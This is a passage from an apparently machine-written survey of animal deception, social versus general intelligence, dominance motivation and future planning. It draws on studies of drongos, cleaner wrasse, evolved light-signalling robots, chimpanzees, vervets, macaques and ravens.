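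A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, a small fraction of a chimpanzee's. But ravens and other songbirds have much more densely packed neurons than primates do, and a raven has about as many neurons in its forebrain as some monkeys. Ravens therefore show that politics doesn't require a large brain or a primate neocortex, though it may still require many neurons.

### Drongos and cleaner fish

Deception without politics is more widespread. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* (2016) cites reports of it in birds, hoofed mammals, foxes and squirrels. *Catch me if you can* (2024) describes free-living mice whose dodging is flexible enough to suggest intentional deception, though doubts about intention apply to mice as much as to monkeys.

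The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird about the size of a starling, steals food by giving false alarms. Drongos in the Kalahari follow meerkats and other birds, and often warn them of real predators. But when one of these animals finds something good to eat, a drongo sometimes gives an alarm when there is no predator, then takes the food when the finder runs for cover. Drongos can also copy the alarm calls of other species. Tom Flower and colleagues reported in 2014 that drongos often switched alarm calls when they repeatedly tried to steal from the same target, and that switching made the theft more likely to succeed. When the researchers played recordings to pied babblers, which drongos often steal from, the babblers soon paid less attention to a repeated call, but not to a series that included a new one.

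Drongos change their ploy when a victim stops responding, which is what Dennett recommended looking for in primates. This is flexible deception by any behavioural standard, and it is more systematic than anything recorded in capuchins. It is also easy to explain if drongos follow a rule of repeating a call while it works and trying another when it fails. Changing tactics in response to a victim is therefore weaker evidence of insight than Dennett's advice suggests. The drongo's victims mostly belong to other species, so the tactic involves no allies or rank.

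The cleaner wrasse is a reef fish no longer than a finger. It eats parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefers to eat their mucus, which is cheating. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter showed in 2006 that clients watch how a cleaner treats others and prefer to visit one they have seen cooperating. Cleaners cheat less when another client is watching. Bshary had also seen some cleaners stroke small clients with their fins, which attracted larger clients that the cleaners then bit.

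This is close to McNally and Jackson's model. The clients are conditional cooperators, and a cleaner that behaves well in public and bites later is a tactical deceiver. The fish adjusts its behaviour to an audience, as a macaque does when it keeps its distance from the top male. A cleaner that often loses clients after biting in front of others could learn to behave well when another fish hovers nearby, with no notion of reputation. The cleaner deals with its clients one after another. In these encounters it does not side with one client against another, and it has no rank among them to gain or lose.

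### Robots that learned to keep quiet

An even simpler system shows how little cognition one part of deception needs. In 2009, Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller reported on small wheeled robots that competed for "food", a marked spot in an arena where robots scored points for staying nearby. Each robot had a camera and a blue light that it could switch on or off. A very small neural network used the robot's sensor readings to control its movement and light. A string of numbers, serving as a genome, set the strength of each connection in the network. After every round, the researchers made the next generation by copying the genomes of the higher-scoring robots, with some recombination and random changes.

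In the early generations, the robots became good at finding the food but flashed their blue lights at random. Since they gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and other robots could use it to find the food. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because there was not room for everyone. Over later generations, the robots evolved to give off less light near the food.

The robots never completely stopped shining their lights near the food. As the light became less informative, shining there became less of a disadvantage, and the pressure to stay dark weakened. The population settled at a low level of information, and the robots still varied a good deal. Like the deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model, they changed the conditions that had made their behaviour advantageous.

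The outcome resembles the silence of the geladas that Kummer and Dunbar described, which did not call when a call would have given them away. But a gelada normally calls and keeps quiet only around certain individuals, while a robot's network stayed the same throughout its life and changed only through selection across generations. No robot learned from a loss, recognised another individual or had an ally, and none could stay silent around one rival and signal to the next.

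## Is social skill a separate faculty or one use of general intelligence?

The robots that evolved to dim their lights near food could not use that ability for anything else. A chimpanzee that hides a courtship from a rival can also use tools and copy a feeding technique from its mother. It may do all this with one set of general abilities, such as memory, self-control and quick learning. Or its social skill may be a separate faculty that evolved for dealing with others and doesn't help with tools. People have used the phrase "Machiavellian intelligence" for both ideas, partly because they confuse the claim that social life caused intelligence to evolve with the claim that the intelligence that evolved is specifically social.

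### A social cause with a general result

Intelligence could have evolved to handle social life without social skill being a separate faculty. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) argued mainly that intelligence evolved for social life. He thought that even apes that use tools seldom need to reason much about practical problems in the wild. Chimpanzees catch termites with probes, but a researcher who tried it could not work out in advance which probe to use or how to move it. He had to learn by trial and error, or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. The gorillas Humphrey watched for two months did little except eat, sleep and play.

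Humphrey concluded that the hard problems came from companions. He thought Robinson Crusoe's life on his island became difficult only when Man Friday arrived. A rival reacts to what an animal does, so the animal has to plan several moves ahead, as in chess. Rivals also belong to the same breeding population, so if cleverer animals leave more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals and the whole species becomes more intelligent.

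Humphrey thought this process had produced an all-purpose intellect, which humans later used for philosophy and science. He wanted someone to devise a laboratory test of social skill, perhaps with a computer-controlled robot as the partner, and expected it to double as a test of high-level intelligence. It could do so only if social skill and high-level intelligence were largely the same ability. He still thought the intellect showed signs of its social origin. A gambler who keeps betting on red because he has lost on red, for example, treats the roulette wheel like a person who will eventually give in. But a faculty restricted to social problems could not easily produce social thinking about a wheel.

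Byrne writes that Chance and Mead had also suggested that social life favoured intelligence in general, as had Jolly. The name later given to the hypothesis left this open. Over the next 30 years, some authors took the hypothesis to predict a specialised social faculty, and others a general advance in intelligence. Byrne points out that a general advance is harder to trace to a social cause, because the resulting intelligence shows up in every domain. It is also hard to decide what counts as social. If an ape learns to process a food plant by watching a companion, it has used a social skill to solve a physical problem.

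Apes could also owe part of their skill with rivals to abilities that evolved for physical tasks, such as getting food. Byrne observes that great apes stand out from monkeys in technical skill, not in group size. They can learn long sequences of hand movements by picking out the structure in what another ape does. He suggests that this ability also helps them make sense of social behaviour, and that it may be how they pass some theory of mind tests.

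### What each view predicts

Psychologists often call a specialised faculty a module. In the strict sense, a module works quickly and automatically, handles only one kind of information and is unaffected by knowledge elsewhere in the mind. Optical illusions are the standard example, since they persist even when we know they are illusions.

The case for general intelligence began with tests of humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the search for a similar factor in animals. It uses *g* for a factor found by comparing individuals of one species and *G* for one found by comparing species.

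The two views make different predictions about four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If social skill is a separate faculty | If it is one use of general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing species | A species can excel at social problems and be poor at others | Species that are good at social problems are good at others too |
| Comparing individuals | An animal's social skill is little guide to its other skills | Animals that do well at one tend to do well at the other |
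| New problems | Social skill does not help with non-social problems | An animal can transfer what it learns from one to the other |
| Failures | An animal can solve a social problem and fail a non-social one with the same logic | It fails about equally at problems of equal difficulty |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Two separate faculties could improve together during evolution, for instance because both benefit from a larger brain. A general learner could also fail at a problem because it never had a chance to learn about it.

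### Deception and tool use across species

The broadest comparison of species is *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011). The team searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of four kinds of behaviour: innovation, learning from others, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). They added Byrne and Whiten's records of tactical deception. This gave them five measures for 62 primate species, which they adjusted for the amount of research published on each.

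They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures the most variation between species. One component captured 65 per cent of that variation. A measure's loading is its correlation with the component. Deception had a loading of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for innovation, 0.82 for social learning, 0.84 for extractive foraging and 0.88 for tool use. The component accounts for about 55 per cent of the variation in deception, which is the square of deception's loading.

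Primates that often deceive also tend to use tools and find new solutions often. We would expect this if one general ability lay behind these behaviours, and it counts against the view that social and technical skills evolved independently.

The link is weaker after correcting for shared ancestry. Closely related species are not independent pieces of evidence, because they resemble one another partly through inheriting the same traits. When Reader and colleagues corrected for this, the loading for deception fell to 0.55, and its square to about 30 per cent. Tool use, social learning and extractive foraging kept loadings between 0.76 and 0.84. In another corrected analysis, which also included group size and diet, deception was associated about equally with the main component and with a second one that mostly reflected group size and a diet low in fruit. The second component could be read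 as Machiavellian, but Reader and colleagues give it little weight because it did not appear in their other analyses.

As with the earlier counts of deception, reporting bias is a concern, because species' reputations for intelligence could produce a common factor on their own. The team got equivalent results without the great apes, and prosimians did not score significantly lower than monkeys, so a bias in favour of apes can't be the whole explanation. But capuchins and baboons also have reputations for intelligence that could bias the reports. Tool use is also concentrated in a few species. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* notes that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins accounted for 96 per cent of the cases in an earlier version of the data.

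The general factor also correlated with how well species did in laboratory tests. Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson compiled those results in 2006, combining nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. In one kind, called reversal learning, an animal learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter moves the food to the other object. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings, with great apes ahead of all other primates. But all nine concerned objects and space, so they show that a genus good at one physical problem is usually good at others. Only the correlation with Reader and colleagues' data connects this to social behaviour.

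Neither result shows that social life was the cause. Group size predicted neither the general factor nor performance in the laboratory, though Reader and colleagues concede that it is a crude measure of social complexity. But Byrne cites a study of Australian magpies in which birds from larger groups were better learners. This comparison within one species suggests that social life can be associated with better learning in general.

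### Why species averages can mislead

A common factor can exist among species without existing among the individuals of any one species. Suppose four animals from each of three species take a social test and a tool test. The table lists each animal's social score first.

| Species | First animal | Second animal | Third animal | Fourth animal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
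| B | 4 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| C | 7 and 7 | 7 and 9 | 9 and 7 | 9 and 9 | 8 and 8 |

The averages correlate perfectly, so anyone who saw only the last column would find a strong *G*. But the correlation within each species is exactly zero, so there is no *g*. Knowing that a member of species C has a high social score for its species doesn't help us guess whether its tool score will be 7 or 9.

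Something like this could happen if social and technical skill were separate faculties that had both improved in the same lineages. Car models with powerful engines usually have good brakes, although the engine doesn't do the braking. Pooling the animals would hide the problem, because the 12 pairs of scores have a correlation of 0.86 that comes entirely from differences between species.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking a real *g*. Burkart and colleagues warn that specialisation can hide it, particularly in the small samples that are normal in primate research. Two chimpanzees might have the same general ability, but if one spent its youth cracking nuts and the other spent it among quarrelling males, each would be better at what it had practised.

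### Do clever chimpanzees have social skills?

Most studies of individual primates have little bearing on social skill because they hardly test it. Researchers have reported a common factor in rhesus macaques using six tasks, none of them social, and in cotton-top tamarins using 11 tasks, one of them social.

The best evidence comes from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that Esther Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2007. Ten tasks concern space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a reward when its container moves or choosing a suitable tool. The other six concern social learning, communication and theory of mind, such as following someone's gaze or working out what someone is trying to do.

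In 2014, William Hopkins, Jamie Russell and Jennifer Schaeffer reported a *g* factor in 99 chimpanzees given 13 of these tasks, four of which were social. By comparing relatives, they estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation in *g*. The results were stable when 86 of the chimpanzees repeated the tasks two years later.

The chimpanzee data are the clearest support for general intelligence within a primate species, but that support is weaker than it appears. In a later analysis of the same data, the loadings of individual tasks on the common factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so some tasks were almost unrelated to it. The result also depends on the statistical method. Researchers often "rotate" the components, redistributing the variation so that each task goes mainly with one component. With rotation, the chimpanzee data seemed to lack a general factor.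 Burkart and colleagues consider rotation unsuitable for finding *g* because it breaks up the general factor, and the unrotated factor did pass a check against chance. Heritability doesn't settle the question either, because genes could affect several faculties at once.

Herrmann and colleagues had reached a different result in 2010, using 15 of the tasks with 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. They found no general factor in either species. The chimpanzees' scores fell into two groups, one of spatial tasks and one that mixed physical and social tasks. The children's fell into three: spatial, physical and social. This is evidence against a single *g*, but also against a separate social faculty in chimpanzees, because their social scores were grouped with some of their physical ones.

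Federica Amici and colleagues also found no general factor when they analysed 17 tasks in 2012. Their 99 animals belonged to seven species: the four great apes, long-tailed macaques, spider monkeys and capuchins. The tasks tested self-control, memory, keeping track of moved objects and understanding that pulling a support brings the food on it closer. None of them was social, although people sometimes cite the study in favour of specialised social intelligence. If the result is right, even physical intelligence is not a single ability in these species.

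Burkart and colleagues offer reasons why such a study might miss a general factor that exists. Seven species is a small sample, and several of them are close in ability. An individual's score also depends on its mood and attention that day, which matters less when researchers average over many animals. These points are sensible, but Burkart and colleagues raise them only against results that show no general factor, and small samples make the positive results less certain too.

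### Children, apes and lemurs

Herrmann and colleagues originally designed the battery to compare species. In 2007 they gave it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did much better than the chimpanzees and orangutans.

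If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that Herrmann's team therefore saw no support for the general intelligence hypothesis. The team proposed that young children have specialised skills for learning from and communicating with others, which later help them acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge and skills.

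The comparison between the children and the apes is not quite even. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and humans ran the tests, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes did not. The result also concerns how humans differ from apes, so it does not show how chimpanzees manage their own politics.

The social tasks also leave out most of what seeking power involves. None required an animal to compete for food, choose an ally or track who outranks whom. Chimpanzees have shown more understanding of what others see when competing for food than when begging for it, so a battery of cooperative tasks may underestimate them. Shultz and Dunbar argue more broadly that the challenges of living in a group go well beyond the social learning and theory of mind that such batteries measure.

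Claudia Fichtel and colleagues gave the battery to three species of lemur in 2020. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks overall, but about as well on the social ones. This is hard to explain with a single ability that rises from lemurs to apes. The three lemur species also did not differ significantly from one another, even though one of them, the grey mouse lemur, forages alone. That is surprising if complex social life drove social skill in particular.

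A simpler explanation may be that the social tasks were too hard, or too strange, for all of these animals. If most species score poorly on a test, similar scores are weak evidence of similar abilities. A social test based on competition, in which chimpanzees do well, would help show whether lemurs still score about as well as they do.

### What vervet monkeys miss

Selective failures may be more informative than test scores, because they occur in an animal's ordinary life. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth described the best-known example in the 1980s, from their work on wild vervet monkeys in Kenya.

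Vervets recognise one another's voices and know which offspring belong to which mother. When Cheney and Seyfarth played a recording of a young vervet's scream to a group of females that included its mother, the others tended to look at her. Byrne also describes monkeys that retaliate for an attack on a relative by targeting a lower-ranking relative of the attacker.

The same monkeys seemed oblivious to some signs of danger. Pythons eat vervets and leave broad, distinctive tracks in the dust, but vervets that came across a fresh track did not become more cautious. Leopards store their kills in trees, and vervets call loudly when they see a leopard. But when Cheney and Seyfarth put a stuffed gazelle in a tree, the vervets gave no alarm. Although vervets can link a scream to a social relationship they aren't observing, they apparently didn't take the carcass as a sign of an unseen leopard.

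This looks like a social faculty that does not extend to other problems. A mistake about pythons could kill a vervet, so if the vervets' ability to learn were general, they should have applied it to pythons above all.

But the social and physical problems differ in more than their subject. A young vervet hears hundreds of screams and often sees the caller's mother run to it at once, so it has many chances to learn the connection. It seldom sees a python soon after seeing a track, and it may not survive long enough to learn what the track means. A track or a carcass is also a trace of an animal that has gone, while a scream comes from one that is still there. Vervets may be poor at reasoning from traces in general. A fair test would give them equally frequent experience of a social trace and a physical one.

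Vervets can also learn about danger from outside their own society. They respond to the alarm calls of superb starlings, which share their habitat. They seem to be good at interpreting the behaviour and voices of animals but poor at interpreting marks in the dust, so their knowledge does not divide neatly between social life and everything else.

### What is a general factor a factor of?

Even strong evidence for *g* or *G* would not show how a primate's mind works. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and that Burkart and colleagues confuse a pattern in test scores with the processes that partly produce those scores. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, add that Burkart and colleagues use "general intelligence" in several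 senses that are not equivalent.

This is a good objection because test scores can correlate without any common ability. Burkart and colleagues describe a model of human development in which mental processes start out independent and then strengthen one another. A chimpanzee with a good memory might learn more about its companions. That knowledge might lead them to tolerate it at close range, where it might pick up more feeding techniques. By adulthood, its memory, social knowledge and tool skills would all be above average. Statistical analysis of scores from animals that developed this way would find a *g*.

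Burkart and colleagues agree that a factor needs independent support, through links to processes known to be general. In mice, where this work has gone furthest, animals that score high on a common factor also tend to have better selective attention and working memory, and training their working memory raises their scores. Nobody had done such a training experiment in primates when Burkart and colleagues wrote their review. Across primate species, though, Deaner's factor is strongly associated with self-control in experiments where an animal has to resist an obvious but wrong move.

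Self-control matters in politics as well. De Waal saw more of it in chimpanzees than in rhesus monkeys, and the Gombe chimpanzee that shut the banana box needed it to leave the food alone. An ape also needs self-control to reach around a transparent barrier, so the ability is not specific to dealing with rivals. At least one part of successful deception therefore looks general.

Transfer of learning from social to non-social problems would be stronger evidence of general intelligence than any correlation. An experimenter could use contests between other monkeys to teach a monkey that when A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C, and then test whether it solves the same problem more quickly with coloured shapes. Burkart and colleagues found no studies of rodents or primates that had related *g* to transfer between different kinds of problem. The closest evidence they and others cite is of animals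 using abilities in situations where they don't normally use them. Reader and colleagues give the example of rooks, which apparently use tools in captivity but not in the wild. Rooks can't have evolved a faculty specifically for tool use if they never use tools in the wild, so a more general ability is the more likely explanation.

### A general learner that watches its companions

A third possibility is that natural selection may bias what an animal notices and leave the rest to learning. Without such a bias, a purely general learner would struggle in a monkey group. At any moment it could attend to the leaves, the weather, a beetle or the expression of the male beside it, and it would need an impossible amount of experience to learn which of these was worth remembering.

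Burkart and colleagues collect examples of biases that determine where an animal's learning begins, but not what it learns. Human infants prefer looking at faces. Monkeys that see another monkey frightened learn to fear snakes much more readily than flowers. In many species, young animals are drawn to whatever others are handling, and young orangutans avoid new objects until they have seen a familiar orangutan use them.

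On this account, a young baboon might inherit an interest in faces, voices and quarrels, then learn who outranks whom with the same memory and powers of association that it uses to learn where water is. Because it attends to thousands of social events, its social knowledge would become rich and quick to use, and might look like a module even though the baboon had learned it all. Burkart and colleagues call such a skill a secondary module, by analogy with a practised chess player who sees a good move without working it out.

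This middle position explains the vervets better than either extreme. They would know a lot about screams, which attract their attention, and little about tracks, which do not. The position is also consistent with Byrne's emphasis on memory and rapid learning, and it fits Reader and colleagues' data, where deception is clearly related to tool use, social learning and extractive foraging, but less closely than those three are to one another.

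This position is hard to test because it can fit almost any result. Researchers could attribute uniform success to the general learner and an uneven profile to the biases. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017) supports the view that both exist and treats the distinction between inherited and learned modules as essential, but that distinction is useful only if researchers can tell the two kinds apart.

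Speed and ease don't show whether a social skill is inherited or learned, since practice can make a learned skill fast and easy too. To tell the two apart, Burkart and colleagues recommend raising animals with another species or another population. If a young macaque grew up among macaques of a more tolerant species and adopted their ways of choosing allies, those ways could not be part of an inherited module. If it kept its own species' habits despite years of contrary experience, inheritance would be the better explanation. Differences between wild populations living in similar conditions would also suggest learning. Researchers already use this argument for tools, because chimpanzees from communities that use sticks see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar neighbours do not.

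A bias toward learning about faces doesn't by itself make an animal want to outrank its companions or use what it knows against them. The desire for status may be inherited separately from the ability to gain it.

Researchers could directly study whether general intelligence (*g*) helps an animal gain power. Burkart and colleagues suggest testing whether animals with a higher *g* rise further in dominance, but they found no primate or rodent study in their review that related *g* to success in real life. The closest evidence comes from two studies of bowerbirds. In one, with 21 males, those that did better across several tasks had more success in mating, but the other, with 11 males, showed no such link. In chimpanzees, strength, age and available allies also affect rank, so a useful study would have to test many young males and follow them for years to see which reached the top.

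## Do animals pursue power as a means to something else, and how far ahead do they plan?

A male chimpanzee can have every ability he needs to reach the top and still rank low if he doesn't care to compete. But most males put considerable effort into striving for high rank, according to *The costs of dominance*. The fights at Arnhem show how dangerous this can be. The link between rank and offspring explains why males evolved to make this effort, but not what a male himself wants.

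A male primate may want to outrank others for its own sake, much as he wants fruit. He may have come to like high rank because food and matings have so often followed it. Or he may want the food and matings, realise that high rank would bring them, and compete for that reason. He is treating power as a means to something else only in this last case.

### How rank can become its own reward

Biologists distinguish a behaviour's function, the effect that led natural selection to favour it, from the animal's motive. A male chimpanzee could hardly learn from experience that high rank brings offspring. A female gives birth about eight months after conceiving, she may have mated with most of the males in the community, and a male has no obvious way to tell which infants are his.

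Selection can make up for what a male can't learn. Suppose some males enjoy winning more than others, their sons inherit this, and they leave 5 per cent more sons because they keep competing when others give up. The ratio of these males to the rest then grows by 5 per cent each generation. If they start as one male in 100, they will be half of all males after about 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years for chimpanzees.

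One way to test whether an animal values something for itself or as a means to something else is to take away the payoff. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food press it less after experimenters pair that food with illness, which suggests that they were pressing for the food. The equivalent test for rank would be to make high rank useless and see whether males still compete for it. Luit's ten weeks as alpha at Arnhem come close, since he hardly mated but kept the position anyway. He may have valued the rank itself, but ten weeks is a short time, and he may instead have expected more matings later or feared what the other two males would do if he gave way.

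Animals also differ in how much they strive. In *Whither dominance?*, Altschul (2024) distinguishes rank from dominance as a personality trait. Rank changes with circumstances, while the trait is a fairly stable tendency to seek high status. A long-term study that Altschul describes found that male chimpanzees with more of this trait held higher ranks throughout their lives, especially from early to middle adulthood. But high rank alone is poor evidence of striving. Female chimpanzees join their hierarchy near the bottom and move up as older females die, so a female can reach a high rank largely by outliving the others.

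### What monkeys will pay to see

In a 2005 experiment, Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt tried to measure directly how much status matters to a monkey. They had thirsty male rhesus macaques choose repeatedly between juice alone and juice with a brief look at a picture, and varied the amounts of juice until a monkey chose both options equally often. If he chose 95 drops with a picture as often as 100 drops alone, the picture was worth five drops to him. If he needed 105 drops with the picture to match 100 drops alone, its value was minus five.

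According to *Neuroethology of reward and decision making*, male monkeys gave up juice to see pictures of high-ranking males' faces or females' hindquarters, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking males. The pictures brought no food, mates or allies, so the monkeys seem to have found seeing high-ranking males rewarding in itself.

But the monkeys gave up juice to look at a high-ranking male, which is different from wanting to be one. A dominant male is dangerous, so even a monkey with no ambition would benefit from watching him. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that the brain can assign social rank a value on the same scale as juice. It provides no evidence that the monkeys work out what the information is for.

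Individual monkeys also value such pictures differently. *Serotonin Transporter Genotype Modulates Social Reward and Punishment in Rhesus Macaques* found that these values depended partly on which version of a gene a monkey carried, though it tested only four animals this way. In *The use of preferred social stimuli as rewards for rhesus macaques*, which measured looking time, two of four monkeys preferred pictures of females, one preferred male faces, and one looked longest at scrambled images.

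### Testosterone and the effects of winning

Hormones can change how ready an animal is to compete without changing what it knows. In 2004 Martin Muller and Richard Wrangham reported that higher-ranking wild male chimpanzees had more testosterone in their urine. *Minimally invasive biomarkers in human and non‐human primate evolutionary biology* cites this study, along with similar findings from gorillas and bearded capuchins, as support for the view that testosterone is a "competition hormone" that adjusts the motivation to gain status.

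Muller and Wrangham tested the challenge hypothesis, which John Wingfield and colleagues proposed for birds in 1990. High testosterone has disadvantages, so males should produce more of it when they have to compete for mates or territory and less at other times. Among the chimpanzees, testosterone and aggression both rose when females that had already given birth were in oestrus.

Other studies give the challenge hypothesis less support. Pappano and Beehner (2014), in *Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge*, used six years of data on wild geladas and found that testosterone's seasonal pattern was very different from its pattern around contests between males. They object that researchers have applied an idea about differences between species to differences between males of the same species. *Testing the Challenge Hypothesis in Stumptail Macaque Males* analysed 700 faecal samples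 from seven males during a stable period. Testosterone was higher in middle- and high-ranking males and rose when males were mating, but was not associated with aggression between males.

A correlation between testosterone and rank doesn't show which comes first, because winning can also affect the hormone system. Matthew Fuxjager, Catherine Marler and colleagues reported in 2010 that male California mice that had won fights in their home cages became more sensitive to testosterone in brain regions involved in reward. These mice are also more likely to win again after a series of victories. If each win makes a male readier to challenge the next rival, he can rise a long way. DomWorld's agents behave similarly, since each win raises the value that decides their next fight. A series of victories over increasingly strong rivals could therefore look planned, even though the male had no goal beyond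 each fight.

### Capable animals that compete less

If the desire for rank came with intelligence, we would expect the most intelligent species to strive for rank the most. Altschul reports that when researchers analyse the personalities of great apes, dominance is the first factor to emerge in every species except orangutans, where it comes second to extraversion. In humans it is only one part of extraversion. But this kind of analysis reflects how much individuals differ in a trait, not how strong the trait is on average. Humans may also want power but be unable to get it. In egalitarian societies, people shun, exile or, in the most serious cases, kill those who try to dominate them.

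Orangutans seem a better example because they live mostly alone, but they do compete for dominance. Altschul notes that when orangutans meet, one often has power over the other. Some adult males have wide cheek pads, called flanges, and a large throat sac. Flanged males avoid one another or fight, sometimes causing serious wounds. Other males stay smaller and unflanged for years, although they can already father offspring. In zoos, males have often remained unflanged while they lived near a flanged male and developed flanges after he was gone. The trigger in the wild is less clear.

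Orangutans compete for dominance, but without the coalition politics of chimpanzees. Scattered fruit is a more likely explanation than a lack of intelligence, because it keeps orangutans apart, and an animal that is usually alone has few chances to recruit an ally or come between two rivals. Orangutans did worse than chimpanzees on the physical tasks in Herrmann's test battery, but they took part in the false-belief studies alongside chimpanzees and bonobos, and some have done very well in planning experiments.

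Among female African elephants, older members of a family group usually outrank younger ones and seldom have to fight about it. Males leave their families as they mature and compete for mates. An adult male periodically enters musth, when his testosterone rises steeply and he becomes far more aggressive. Joyce Poole, who studied elephants at Amboseli in Kenya, found that a male in musth can dominate a larger male that is not. When the smaller male's musth ends, the ranks reverse again. His intelligence presumably stays the same throughout, so a large change in competitiveness doesn't require a change in intelligence.

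### Saving a tool for later

An animal that treats rank as a means has to act now for a later benefit, possibly to meet a need it doesn't feel yet. In 1997 Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis put forward the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, that only humans can anticipate needs different from their current ones.

Researchers have mostly tested planning with tools. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call worked with bonobos and orangutans that had learned to use a plastic pipe to get grapes out of a container. In the test, a transparent panel blocked the container, and the ape could take any of four objects when it left. An hour later, the panel and the objects left behind were gone, so the ape could get the grapes only if it had taken the pipe and brought it back.

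Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that six apes succeeded in seven of 16 trials on average, with scores from two to 15. Two of them then had to keep the tool for 14 hours overnight. According to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, an orangutan named Dokana brought the right tool in seven of 11 trials and a bonobo named Kuno did better, while Science News puts their success at about half. In a control, the researchers repeatedly removed the grapes before the ape came back. Two of four apes then never brought the pipe and the other two seldom did, so the apes were not just carrying it out of habit.

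The case closest to a struggle for power is that of Santino, a captive chimpanzee who threw stones at visitors to Furuvik Zoo in Sweden as part of his dominance displays. Mathias Osvath reported on him in 2009. *Chimpanzee collects ammo for “premeditated” tourist-stoning* (Yong, 2009) describes how keepers found five piles of stones on the shore of his island, all on the side facing the public. A keeper hid and watched for five days. Santino calmly gathered stones from the moat in the morning, before the zoo opened, and threw them hours later, when he was agitated. He later broke pieces off the island's concrete and added them to the piles. He seemed to be preparing for a mood he was not yet in, which the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis rules out.

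These were observations rather than trials, so there is no success rate, and nobody saw how Santino made his first piles. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* partly fills this gap with observations from 2010. That year's first visitors backed away whenever Santino displayed. The next day, after they had left, he carried a heap of hay to the shore and put projectiles under it. When they came back an hour later, he sat beside the hay and threw a projectile without displaying first. Over the season, observers recovered 46 projectiles, 35 from hiding places. Santino displayed before seven of eight throws or attempted throws with visible projectiles, and before none of eight with hidden ones.

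The first hay heap is hard to explain as a repeat of something that had worked before. But this is one animal in an unusual setting. Santino was already the dominant male and the only adult male in his group, so he was preparing to display power rather than to rise in rank.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave similar tests to five hand-raised ravens, which don't normally use tools. The birds learned to open a box with a particular stone and to trade a particular token to a person for food. They then chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones, while the box and the trading partner were out of sight. In later tests, the tray also held a piece of food they could have at once.

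| Test | Wait | Tool | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food on the tray | 15 minutes | Used in 79% of trials | 78% of chosen tokens exchanged |
| No food on the tray | 17 hours | Used in 89% of trials | Exchanged in 96% of trials |
| Food on the tray | 15 minutes | Chosen in 74% of trials | Chosen in 73% of trials |
| Food on the tray, better reward close by | Very short | Chosen in 100% of trials | Chosen in 100% of trials |

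The ravens picked the useful object in all eight of their first trials, counting both kinds of object. Kabadayi and Osvath take this as evidence that the ravens had not formed a habit during the test. They also argue that a raven that just liked the token would choose it equally often whatever the delay, but these birds chose it more often when the wait for the better reward was shorter.

### Liking the right object

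All these animals had been rewarded for using the correct object before the test began. Daniel Povinelli raised this objection to the ape study, telling Science News that the apes had trained only with the pipe and that the other objects "might as well be books of Shakespeare". He added that most of the apes did not bring the pipe consistently until halfway through, which would fit with their learning to associate it with grapes.

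In 2018 Johan Lind showed with a computer model how far such associations could go. In his model, an animal learns what to do when it sees an object, and the object itself gains value if it leads to something good. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. If *w* is the object's learned value, each experience changes it to

*w* + *α*(*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

where *u* is the inborn value of what follows, *w*′ is the learned value of what follows, and *α* is the speed of learning.

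Suppose that food has an inborn value of 1 and no learned value, and that *α* is 0.1. A token that starts at zero is worth 0.41 after five exchanges for food and 0.97 after 35, the number of training exchanges the ravens had. An object that never led to food is still worth nothing. The raven picks the token on its first trial because it likes it, and will even pass up a piece of food worth less than 0.97. The length of the wait doesn't affect this choice. Hours later, the sight of the trading partner prompts the bird to hand the token over, as it learned to do in training.

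Lind's simulations produced results similar to those of both the ape and the raven experiments. Like GrooFiWorld, they show what a simple process could do rather than what the animals did. But they make first-trial success much weaker evidence of planning, because the useful object gained its value during training. The effect of delay doesn't settle the question either. In the last raven test, the birds walked past the box or the trading partner just before choosing, and this reminder could have made the object more attractive. Osvath has accepted a similar point about apes. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save an object and trade it later, which an earlier study had suggested they couldn't do, but acknowledged that they might have chosen the object because of the rewards it had brought in training.

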